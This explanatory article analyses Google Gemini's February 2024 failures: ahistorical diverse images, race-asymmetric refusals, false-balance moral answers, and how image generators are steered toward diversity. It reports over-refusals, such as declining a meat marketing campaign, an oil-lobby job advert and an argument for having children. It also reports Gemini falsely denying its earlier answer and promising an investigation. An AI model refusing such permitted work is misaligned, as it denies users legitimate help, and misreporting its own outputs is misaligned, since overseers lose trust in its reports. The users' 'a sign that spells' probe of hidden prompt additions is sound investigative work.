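# Google Gemini's image and text failures of February 2024 as misapplied guidance

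## What Gemini drew, and how Google responded

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew people of several races and both sexes in roles that almost only white men had held, such as Nazi soldiers and the founders of the United States. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people but fulfilled the same requests for Black or Chinese people. On 22 February, three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. Around the same time, users shared written answers in which Gemini would not say which of two parties had done more harm, even when one of them was Hitler.

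Guidance to show a range of people is reasonable when someone asks for a picture of a football player or a teacher. Gemini also applied it in cases where it clearly didn't fit, and people have disagreed since about how this happened and who was at fault.

### A chatbot with an image generator attached

Gemini's chatbot was a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2. The leading image generators of the time were diffusion models. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) explains that these models learn to remove noise added to pictures during training, so they can then start from pure noise and refine it step by step into a picture. When a user asked for an image, the chatbot passed a description to the image generator and showed the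 results, often four of them, with a sentence or two of text.

A company can steer a product like Gemini at several points. Post-training, or tuning, is further training that changes a raw model so that it follows its maker's policies. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, which the user normally does not see, without changing the model itself. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), companies typically add such instructions after bad publicity because they cost less than filtering the training pictures or tuning the model.

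A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines a request. Some refusals come from a fixed filter on certain words or names. Others come from tuning, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but can also lead it to decline harmless ones that resemble them.

### From launch to pause

Google released its chatbot in March 2023 under the name Bard. On 1 February 2024, Google's post *Bard's latest updates* announced that Bard could now make images for free, in English and in most countries. The post mentioned filters against pictures of named people and guardrails to limit violent, offensive or sexually explicit content, but not the race or sex of the people in the pictures. On 8 February, Google renamed the chatbot Gemini.

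Complaints grew loud around 20 February. Crimmins, in *Why Google's new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence*, traces them to Das, an engineer who had worked at Google. Das wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people, and attached pictures of mostly non-white women that Gemini had made when he asked for women from particular countries. Brown (2024), in *Reason*, starts instead with @EndWokeness, a popular account that posted Gemini's images of Vikings and Founding Fathers. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread such posts, and the complaints soon became a political argument about Google's leanings.

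Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February. In a statement reported by Robertson for The Verge, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, it conceded "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but called the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures "generally a good thing" because people around the world used it. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, went a little further in his own post. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that Google designed image generation to reflect its "global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, adding, "Images of a person walking a dog are universal!" He said historical contexts had "more nuance to them" and Google would tune further to allow for that.

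Krawczyk's post already distinguishes open-ended requests, where he thought variety was right, from historical ones, where he admitted a fault. It does not mention the refusals. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* noted that neither he nor Google had immediately answered users who said the problem extended beyond historical figures.

The next morning, Thursday 22 February, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, blamed tuning that lacked exceptions and a model that had grown too cautious. On Tuesday 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", as NPR reported in *Google CEO Pichai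 says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Google began restoring pictures of people in August.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, cutting its market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, according to Dow Jones figures in Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Fortune (2024) reported that some critics wanted Pichai to resign or be fired.

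### Variety where the request ruled it out

The best-known pictures show German soldiers. The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies* describes how one user got them. Gemini refused his request for a German soldier in 1943, but when he asked for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelled, it produced images of several people of colour in German uniform. The misspelling may have slipped past a filter, but Gemini's answers varied so much between attempts that repeating the correctly spelled request might also have worked. A colleague of Robertson's got similar pictures from Gemini's mobile app, apparently showing a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

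Gemini drew the picture that @EndWokeness made famous in response to a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". The Founding Fathers, the eighteenth-century politicians who established the United States, were all white men. According to The Washington Post, the picture showed a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account got a non-white man and a Black woman when it asked for a Viking, and an Indian woman and a Black man when it asked for a pope. Kamali and colleagues later listed another Gemini picture, of George Washington as a Black man in a white wig, among images that contradict known history.

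Some of these images are more defensible than others. The Washington Post pointed out that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-age Britain, and that several cardinals with a chance of becoming pope were Black Africans. A Black pope is therefore possible, while a female pope would break a rule of the Catholic Church. The images of German soldiers and Founding Fathers have no such defence, and neither does a set of Vikings with no Scandinavian-looking man, even if Black people did live among Vikings.

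Much of the early anger was about pictures of present-day people, where the criticism is weaker. Das's examples included requests for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". Robertson observed that both countries have women of colour, and that the request for an American woman raises a real question of how to represent a mixed population in a few portraits. Her own request for one returned at least two women who looked white.

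### Refusals

The other complaints concerned requests that named a race, with users comparing the results for different races. The New York Times reported that Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples but refused to draw white ones. In the screenshots, Gemini replied that it was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", in order to avoid "harmful stereotypes and biases". The technology site DIGIT reproduced another comparison, in which Gemini drew four versions of a Black king and queen but none of a white king and queen. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes two more cases. One user could get a picture of a Black family but not a white one. Another could get pictures of a Black scientist and a Hispanic scientist but not a white one, even with the words "Caucasian" and "European".

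Fox's reporters also tested Gemini several times. It declined to show a white person, writing that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes". It also declined to show a Black person, but offered pictures that celebrated Black achievement, and then produced Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and others. It fulfilled the parallel requests about Native Americans and Asians, but wrote that it was "hesitant" about white people because the media had long favoured them. These exchanges probably do not test the image generator. Google had put in filters against generating named people, so the pictures of Angelou and Obama were presumably photographs from the web.

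### How often it happened

The evidence consists of users' screenshots and the results of at most a few dozen requests that reporters made before the pause. The reporters' results are more useful because they include unremarkable ones.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson | the Founding Fathers | almost all white men |
| Crimmins | the Founding Fathers | several white men and one man of colour |
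| Robertson | a US senator from the 1800s | apparently three women of colour and an Asian American man |
| Robertson | an American president from the 1800s | refused |
| Crimmins | an American | a white man, an Asian woman, an Indigenous man and a Black woman |
| Crimmins | a white person; a Black person | both refused |
| The Washington Post | a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer, a gay couple | white people |

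CNN's *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash* (2024) adds three tests from 21 February. The prompt "a pope" produced a man and a woman, neither of them white. The chatbot described its images for "a white farmer in the South" as showing farmers of "a variety of genders and ethnicities", so the system overrode the race the user had specified. But "an Irish grandma in a pub in Dublin" produced jolly, elderly white women with beer and soda bread.

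No simple rule seems to explain these results. The variety does not seem to have been limited to requests for one unnamed member of a group ("a Founding Father", "a senator"), because a user whom Morris quotes asked for "the Founding Fathers" and complained of the result. He wrote that asking for more accuracy only made it worse. Das warned that other people's results would differ, because the outputs were probabilistic and Google was probably running experiments all the time. Gemini also behaved differently on a phone and on a desktop computer.

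Nobody published a count, and the Post's reporters said it was unclear how widespread the problem was. Screenshots cannot settle the question because people post the results that surprise them, and by 21 February some were trying to get Gemini to draw a white man as a game. Popular Science could not reproduce the users' findings, but this is weak evidence against them because the only test its article describes took place on Thursday morning, after Google had turned the feature off. We can be confident that both faults were real because several newsrooms ran into them independently and Google admitted them. The general claim that Gemini could not or would not draw white people is false. It is also doubtful that the refusals applied only to white people, since Crimmins got the same refusal for a Black person.

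### The same pictures from Meta

Other companies' image generators made similar mistakes. On 1 March, a week after the pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported tests of Imagine, the image generator that Meta had built into Instagram and Facebook. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed diverse groups, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women. A request for professional American football players produced only women. Imagine did not respond to "pope", but drew Black popes when the reporter asked for a group of popes. It produced no images for requests containing "Nazi" or "slave". PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) found that by Monday 4 March the same requests gave less inaccurate pictures, so Meta may have changed something over the weekend. Adobe's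 generator, Firefly, also drew Black soldiers in Nazi Germany, according to The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality*.

Imagine ran on Meta's own model, which Meta had trained on public pictures from its sites. The resemblance counts against any explanation specific to Google, but not against industry-wide explanations, whether they appeal to a shared technique or shared opinions.

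### What a rule says and what it is for

Gemini could follow the wording of a rule exactly and still defeat its evident purpose, which is what a competent reader would understand the rule to be for, even if the wording doesn't say so. Suppose the rule is to vary the race and sex of people in pictures. Raghavan explained the thinking with the examples of football players and someone walking a dog, where a user may well want to see more than one type of person. Varied pictures of dog walkers are accurate, because all kinds of people walk dogs. The wording also covers a German soldier of 1943, but an illustrator given the same rule by an editor would not apply it to him, because a varied set of German soldiers would misrepresent who fought for Hitler.

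The refusals are harder to describe in this way. The replies cited a ban on pictures "based on specific ethnicities". To the letter, that ban stops a Chinese couple as surely as a white one, and Crimmins, who could get neither a white person nor a Black one, saw something like the literal application. When Gemini drew the Chinese couple and refused the white one, it was not even following the words. (The words may not be Google's, either. A language model composes its stated reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and they need not match any instruction that its maker wrote.)

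Avoiding stereotypes, the purpose given in the replies, doesn't explain why Gemini treated the two couples differently either. Making up for the long predominance of white people in the media would explain it, and that is the reason Gemini gave Fox Business for its hesitation. If that was Google's aim, the refusals were not a misapplication of its guidance. Raghavan denied that it was, writing that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

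## The text answers that would not draw moral distinctions

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, and over the next few days users turned their attention to its written answers. When asked to compare a mass murderer with a minor public nuisance, Gemini sometimes listed points about each and left the reader to decide which was worse. This is false balance, which means presenting a question that has a clear answer as one on which reasonable people differ.

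Gemini's text answers went wrong in different ways, though critics tended to group them together. In most of the famous exchanges, Gemini declined to rank two things that are easy to rank. It was slow to condemn paedophilia when users asked about it, and it gave a firm but absurd answer when one asked about misgendering and nuclear war. A single explanation is unlikely to cover all of these failures.

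### Hitler and the memes

On Sunday 25 February, Nate Silver, founder of the polling site FiveThirtyEight, posted Gemini's answer to the question "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* (2024), Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say who definitively impacted society more". The answer noted that people had criticised Musk's tweets as insensitive and that Hitler's actions had led to the deaths of millions, but left it "up to each individual to decide".

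Silver was repeating someone else's question. His post, which the technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced, begins "I was able to replicate this!" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), identifies a post from three hours earlier as the probable original.

Business Today's *Internet is furious because Gemini is unable to answer* (2024) printed a longer version of the reply. In it, Gemini distinguished expressing an opinion from promoting violence, and wrote that nobody had shown that Musk's tweets incited violence, whereas Hitler's actions "directly led to the death of millions of people". The next sentence was "There is no right or wrong answer", although the reply already contained everything a reader needs to settle the question.

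Users got similar replies about other pairs. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) describes a screenshot in which Gemini said it was "difficult to say definitively" whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Sean Davis, who runs the conservative magazine The Federalist, asked Gemini to choose between Stalin and Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account. According to Fox News, Gemini called this "a very complex issue" with "no easy answer". According to Stratechery, Gemini also would not say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike).

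One user quoted by Business Today saw nothing wrong with declining to answer, and didn't see why people would want a bot's view on which of two people had been worse for society when its job was to supply facts. This view has some merit, but a chatbot can decline to rank two people without implying that the matter is open. ChatGPT didn't rank Musk and Hitler either, but it replied that comparing Musk's memes with a man "responsible for the Holocaust and World War II" was not "a fair or reasonable comparison". Gemini could also reject a comparison. Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024) reports that when a user asked it to compare Hitler with Barack Obama, it immediately called the question "inappropriate and misleading".

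### Paedophilia

On Friday 23 February Frank McCormick, a conservative commentator, asked Gemini "Is pedophilia wrong". According to Fox News, Gemini replied that the question was "multifaceted" and needed an answer "that goes beyond a simple yes or no". It then distinguished an involuntary attraction to children from acting on it. Answering other questions from McCormick, it wrote that calling everyone with such an attraction evil was "inaccurate and harmful" and could discourage people from seeking help.

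Within a day, a Google spokesperson told Fox News that the answer was "appalling and inappropriate" and that the company was preparing an update to stop Gemini from showing it. Some later coverage, including NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet* (2024), attached this statement to the Hitler answer, but Fox's report shows that Google was talking about McCormick's screenshots.

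Gemini's answer about pedophilia is easier to defend than Google's apology suggests. The question has two readings, because in clinical use the word means an attraction, while in ordinary use it often means the sexual abuse of children. San Jose Inside's opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence Thinks It's Perfectly Ready to Serve* points out that in the screenshots Gemini did call acting on the attraction clearly wrong. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about almost everything else Gemini wrote that week, thought this reply totally reasonable. Its main fault was that it drew the distinction before condemning abuse. Someone who asks that question in three words most likely has abuse in mind, so a competent reply would condemn it first.

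### Misgendering and nuclear war

On Saturday 24 February, an X user called The Rabbit Hole posted another exchange with Gemini. The New American quotes the question as "Is it okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse?" Jenner is a transgender woman, so misgendering her means referring to her as a man. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reports that Gemini's reply began "No".

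Gemini did not quite write that misgendering is worse than nuclear annihilation, which is how BGR described its position. A person can think an act is forbidden whatever the consequences without thinking it worse than those consequences, as many people do about torture. But it makes no sense to treat a discourteous pronoun this way when billions of lives are at stake, and Jenner herself said she would prefer the misgendering. Gemini also didn't stand by its "No". As Brussels Signal quotes it, the reply went on to call misgendering hurtful and nuclear war devastating, and then described the choice as a personal one with "no right or wrong answer".

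Musk called Gemini's answers extremely alarming, but his own company's chatbot, Grok, which he had promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, gave nearly the same answer. The Daily Dot (2024) reproduces Grok's reply to Robert Graham, a technology expert, that nobody should misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Others got more nuanced replies from Grok, though one still ended by ruling out misgendering "even in the face of global catastrophe". A year earlier, ChatGPT had argued that nobody may utter a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear war. So chatbots from at least three companies, including one whose owner was hostile to the rule, had turned a reasonable rule about courtesy into one without exceptions.

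A chatbot that does rank two things can get the ranking terribly wrong. Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk's Brain* (2025) reports that Grok, made to choose between vaporising Musk's mind and killing the world's 16 million Jews, chose the killing. This single reply doesn't show how often chatbots give such answers, but it does suggest why a company might prefer a chatbot that is reluctant to rank people.

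### What other people could reproduce

Gemini's text answers varied from one attempt to the next, as its pictures had. People did repeat several of the exchanges, with mixed results.

| Question | First known post | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's memes or Hitler | 25 February, hours before Silver's | Silver and others got similar answers; The Wall Street Journal did not |
| Libertarians or Stalin | by 25 February | The Wall Street Journal got a different answer |
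| Libs of TikTok or Stalin | Davis, 23 February | Fox News got a very similar answer the next day |
| "Is pedophilia wrong" | McCormick, 23 February | Fox News got one evasive answer and one firmer one |
| Misgendering Jenner | The Rabbit Hole, 24 February | users of Grok got much the same answer |

When Fox tried the paedophilia question a second time, Gemini first declined to answer and then answered that paedophilia was "never right".

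The Wall Street Journal's failure to repeat the Hitler and Stalin exchanges is weaker evidence than it looks. Its reporters tried on Monday 26 February, after the screenshots had spread, and used Gemini Advanced, the paid version, which ran on a more powerful model. They may have been testing a different system, a corrected one, or both. Al-Sibai's *Google Chatbot Refused to Say Whether Elon Musk Is Better* reports that Gemini no longer gave the notorious reply when her publication, Futurism, tried the Hitler question. Gemini had also earlier said no to using a racial slur to avert a nuclear apocalypse, but it allowed this when Futurism asked.

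Mowshowitz's attempt is the strangest. Gemini told him that comparing Musk with Hitler was deeply offensive and denied that it would ever have written anything else. When he quoted Silver's screenshot to it, it reversed itself, expressed great concern and promised an investigation. (A chatbot's account of its own past answers is worth very little, and nothing suggests that it could start an investigation.)

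The evidence for these text answers is better than the evidence for many of the pictures. For at least two questions, Gemini gave different people similar answers within a day or so, which rules out both forgery and a one-off accident. The evidence doesn't show how often Gemini failed this way, because nobody reported how many ordinary moral questions it answered sensibly in the same week.

### Requests that got help on one side only

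Gemini did take sides in some answers. Brussels Signal reports that it refused to write a job advert for a group that lobbies for American oil and gas companies, and suggested a post in renewable energy instead. It also refused to write a marketing campaign for eating more meat, citing Google's AI Principles. When one user entered "I'm proud to be half-white" and "I'm proud to be half-black", Gemini urged care with the first and called the second "awesome".

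Mowshowitz collected more of these answers and noted which he could reproduce. Gemini would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that God endowed people with them. It refused one user's request for an argument in favour of having children, but would argue against having them. When Mowshowitz tried the request himself, he got a half-hearted case with a lecture on environmental impact. On Tuesday 27 February he could still reproduce the meat refusal, but not a refusal to write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos.

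These are over-refusals, since an advert for a meat company does none of the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent. They are also evidence that Gemini had not simply learned to have no views. Critics took them as proof of political slant. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* gives a different account, in which Gemini can misread its guidelines and refuse a reasonable question about one side of an issue while answering the same question about the other, which "may give the impression that Gemini is biased". If these errors were random, they should affect both sides about equally. Most of the published screenshots show the same slant, but most of the people searching for examples were looking for that slant.

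### Where the false balance may have come from

Google conceded that Gemini's answers about Libs of TikTok and paedophilia were both wrong, but did not explain the cause of either in its statements to Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. Raghavan's explanation, published on 23 February, was about the images. What follows is therefore inference.

The most likely explanation is that Google had trained Gemini to offer several viewpoints on contested questions, and that Gemini also did so on questions that only resembled them. According to Google's overview, Gemini is supposed to give multiple perspectives on "subjective topics" unless the user asks for a particular one. The overview describes these as topics that facts and authoritative sources can't settle, "like a subjective opinion on 'best' or 'worst'". Asking which of two people did more harm is very close to asking who was worse, so Gemini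 may have treated such questions as subjective.

This wording comes from the version of the overview that Google last updated on 25 July 2024, five months after the episode. Google revises the text from time to time, and an earlier edition, *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023), covered the chatbot's previous version. The July wording is good evidence of what the company wanted from Gemini, but it doesn't prove what Gemini's trainers told it in February.

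The overview also describes how such guidance would get into the model. Google first trains Gemini on excellent answers that experts write or review. People then compare pairs of answers, and their preferences are used to train a reward model, which scores Gemini's replies. Training pushes Gemini toward replies that score well. If raters preferred balanced answers whenever a question touched on presidents, parties or abortion, the reward model would learn to give high scores to replies like "it is difficult to say, both have been criticised, you must decide" when the question was "who is worse, A or B?" Few people writing training examples would think of pairing Hitler with memes, and unless the examples included such lopsided comparisons, nothing in this process would teach Gemini to check first whether A and B were anywhere near equally bad.

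The phrase "no right or wrong answer" appears in both the Hitler and Jenner replies, which have nothing else in common. Gemini used "difficult to say definitively" for both libertarians and Libs of TikTok. It seems to have attached stock endings to a certain kind of question, whatever the facts. It did so even when the question involved no villain. Mowshowitz asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, and Gemini told him that this was a complex question.

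Google's chatbot also had this habit when it was still called Bard. In *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils*, a Tom's Hardware opinion piece from that period, Avram Piltch asked Bard whether slavery was beneficial. Bard replied that there was "no easy answer" and listed pros and cons. Microsoft's Bing Chat replied that slavery had benefited only slave owners. Yash Sheth, a former Google employee, told The Wall Street Journal that rival chatbots could produce answers as controversial as Gemini's. They probably could, as Grok's reply about Jenner shows, but the rivals did better on slavery and Hitler, so false balance is not inevitable in language models.

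Google later offered another explanation in *Our approach to the Gemini app*, which lists "unusual questions" among the known difficulties and gives the example "should you insult someone to prevent a murder?" Google writes that the answer may be common sense, but the scenario is so unlikely that serious answers "rarely if ever appear in public training data". The example looks like a tactful version of the Jenner question, and the explanation is plausible for that question. It doesn't work for questions about slavery or truth-telling, because people have written a great deal about both.

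Guidance other than neutrality could also have misfired. The "No" about misgendering looks like the result of a prohibition written without exceptions. The refusal to call people with paedophilia evil resembles the result of a rule against prejudice. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* now tell Gemini not to suggest that protected groups are "fundamentally evil". A model that had stretched a similar rule to cover a group that no law protects might warn, as Gemini did, that generalising about "entire groups of people" leads to discrimination.

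### One rule and two questions

It is easier to see how a neutrality rule misfires by writing one down. This one is invented:

> When a user asks for a value judgement, do not take a side. Set out the main views and let the user decide.

Suppose a user asks, "Is inheritance tax fair?" Fairness is a matter of value, so the rule applies. The chatbot explains that supporters think large inheritances give some people an unearned start in life, and that opponents think parents are entitled to pass on money they have already paid tax on, but it doesn't take a side. This is a good answer because two people can agree on who pays the tax and how much it raises and still disagree about whether it is fair. A company with hundreds of millions of users also has good reason not to push them toward one view.

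Now the user asks whether Musk's memes or Hitler had the worse effect on society. Which is worse is also a value judgment, so the rule applies again. The chatbot must set out views without taking a side, so it reports that the memes offended people and that Hitler killed millions, then leaves the decision to the user. It has followed the rule at every step, and its answer is close to the one Silver got.

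One more sentence separates the two questions:

> Do this only where informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about the answer.

The tax question meets this condition, but the Hitler question doesn't, because nobody who knows what Hitler did and what a meme is would hesitate over the answer. With the condition in place, the chatbot answers "Hitler". A human assistant would apply the condition without being told, because the rule is evidently meant to stop the company from steering users on matters that are really in dispute.

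The condition also works for harder cases if the chatbot applies it to each part of a question separately. Informed people agree that sexually abusing children is wrong, so a reply about paedophilia should condemn the abuse. They disagree about how to regard someone who has the attraction but never acts on it, so the reply can give a range of views on that part. On truth-telling, they agree that people should generally tell the truth but disagree about the exceptions.

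The wording of the condition matters. Google's published version depends on whether facts and authoritative sources can verify the answer. Historians can verify how many people Hitler killed, but no source can verify that killing them was worse than posting memes. Read literally, Google's version would therefore have the chatbot treat the Hitler question neutrally. A test based on disagreement avoids that problem, but it measures what people think rather than what is true. Many informed Americans disagreed about slavery in 1800, and a chatbot following that test then would have given something like Bard's answer.

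### Where Google has since drawn the line

On 25 July 2024, Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* reported on documents describing how Google wanted Gemini to behave. They include policy guidelines, which cover harms such as instructions for self-harm, incitement and dangerous medical errors, but contain no rule about moral neutrality. The rule on neutrality is in *Our approach to the Gemini app*, and it depends on whether a question has "a clear answer". If asked whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better, Gemini should explain that people differ. If asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should first explain that it wasn't, and only then mention the popular arguments.

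This test suits the Hitler question better than verifiability does, but Google illustrates it with a matter of taste and a matter of fact. None of its worked examples has a user asking whether something plainly evil is wrong.

In the same document, Google also tells Gemini to respond "with a range of views" whenever a user asks for an "opinion" without sharing their own, and here it leaves out the condition about clear answers. If Gemini followed that instruction literally, it would give a range of views to a user who typed "In your opinion, who was worse for society, Hitler or Elon tweeting memes?"

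## How image generators are told to vary the people they draw

Companies began telling image generators to vary people because, without such instructions, the generators kept drawing the same kinds of people. When OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 in April 2022, the prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits and "nurse" produced women, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*. The Google researchers who built the first Imagen warned in 2022 of "social and cultural exclusion and bias", and such concerns contributed to Google's decision not to release a public demo, according to WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

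### What the generators drew without guidance

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, measured the problem in Stable Diffusion, a generator whose components anyone can inspect. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. They labeled the pictures using CLIP, the component of Stable Diffusion that links words to images. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over photographs of people who had described themselves as white, did the same for other groups, and gave each generated picture the label of the closest average.

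By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, while 56% of real software developers in the United States described themselves as white. All the generated flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers were female. Besides exaggerating existing majorities, the pictures reversed a real difference between cooks and chefs. American cooks are more often white than American chefs are, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white, which matches the prestige of the two jobs better than the statistics.

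The 99% figure is approximate, because CLIP has biases of its own and every face had to be given one of only three racial labels (white, Black or Asian). But the researchers also describe the developers' faces as almost all pale, so the overall finding is probably right.

The stereotypes come largely from the training pictures, which companies collect from the web. *GLEaN* (2026) examined pictures of nurses in one such collection and found dolls and sexualised costumes among them. A request also leaves out most of what a picture has to show. When someone types "software developer", the generator must draw a face, and it draws the kind that usually accompanied those words in training. If 70 of every 100 training pictures of developers showed white men, a generator that favoured the typical picture could draw white men nearly every time. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using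 Concept Graphs* (2026) cites studies that found bias being amplified in this way both during training and when people use the finished model.

Filtering training pictures for safety can worsen gender bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered pictures sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full set. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures in the next version, partly to reduce this bias.

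### Four ways to change the mix

The easiest way to vary the people an image generator draws is to add words to the user's prompt. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, took two such additions from earlier research. One is "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other asks for the picture "if all individuals can be" a member of the group in question, whatever their sex or race. Because the wording is fixed, it changes a request for a Viking in the same way as a request for a firefighter.

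Asking for diversity in the prompt also doesn't always work. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding "from diverse cultures" produced a better mix of software developers, but images of a "terrorist" still showed people with Middle Eastern features. They suspect that the model treated "diverse" as meaning "other than white". Even "a white poor person" mostly produced people with darker skin, some of them with blue eyes.

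In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's request with a fuller description. "A firefighter" might become "a middle-aged Indian woman in a firefighter's helmet, standing beside an engine". A language model contains a good deal of historical information, so it could in principle detect that Vikings need different treatment from firefighters. Whether it does depends on how its developers instructed or trained it.

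Steering leaves the words alone and changes the calculation that produces the picture. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, describe the gradual move from noise to a picture in recent generators with the equation

dx/dt = v(x, t, c)

where x is the unfinished picture, t is how far the process has gone, c is the prompt and v is the direction of the next change. In its simplest form, steering replaces v with v + w·d. Here d is a direction that makes a face look, say, more female, and w sets the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues apply their own push inside the network, at a few layers and for part of the process. A system can choose the direction by tossing a coin for each picture, which evens out the sexes over many pictures but takes no account of the prompt.

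Fine-tuning towards a target mix changes the generator itself. Developers choose a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, and train the model further with a penalty that grows as its pictures move away from that target. Chen and colleagues object that this is expensive, that every new target requires more training, and that the changes can damage the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning also leaves no written rule to read or correct. If the training examples are all doctors and firefighters, nobody can be sure how the model will draw soldiers without testing it.

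### How OpenAI did it, and how users found out

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make the people in DALL·E 2's pictures reflect the world's population more accurately. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The announcement did not give the two percentages behind that ratio, so it is hard to tell how varied the pictures had become.

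OpenAI did not say what the technique was, but users worked it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". If the system was adding words to the end of prompts, they would appear on the sign. The pictures showed people holding signs that read "woman", "black" or "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, who asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man captioned "BLACK MALE". DALL·E 2 rarely produced readable words that weren't in the prompt, so coincidence is unlikely.

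An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Offert and Phan argued that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". That is a fair description of the method, but it isn't much of an objection when the request is for an ordinary firefighter, because the user gets a reasonable picture either way. The secrecy is harder to defend, because users who don't know about the added words can't tell why a picture came out wrong or ask for the words to be removed.

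OpenAI's rule already made an exception for requests that named a race or sex, which the system was supposed to leave unchanged. But a request can determine who the people are without naming either, as "a Founding Father" does, and OpenAI's published exception doesn't cover such cases.

### What is known about Gemini's system

Google never gave a confirmation as specific as OpenAI's. Its most direct statement is Raghavan's post, which says that Google "tuned" the image feature so that users would receive a range of people. Strictly, "tuning" means further training, but engineers also use the word loosely for any adjustment, including a change to a prompt. Raghavan didn't specify which he meant or which model Google had tuned, and he didn't mention a hidden instruction or prompt rewriting. Tom's Guide wrote in *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* that Google was looking for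 a safe way to "adjust the instructions", but that wording is the site's own.

Users found evidence of added wording, though it was less clear than Baio's signs. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* notes that Gemini often introduced its pictures with the word "diverse" when the user hadn't asked for variety. The same page reproduces an exchange that Alex Kolicich posted on X. He asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips. Gemini declined, citing policy restrictions, and offered a description that "incorporates the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". His visible request mentioned none. The system had probably added an instruction to his message, and the chatbot treated it as his.

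Gemini described eight people of several ethnicities, with a balance of men and women. Fairchild's founders were eight white men. If the screenshot is genuine, Gemini got the number of founders right, so its errors about who they were probably didn't come from a lack of historical knowledge.

Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves an X user's note disputing a screenshot with the same wording. The note argues that "you mentioned" shows that the original request had asked for diversity, and that the prompt was in editing mode, where a user can change the text. If someone had asked for diversity and then edited the request after the reply, the result would look like this. The objection weakens the screenshot as proof of a hidden instruction, but it doesn't explain the varied pictures that reporters got from plain requests.

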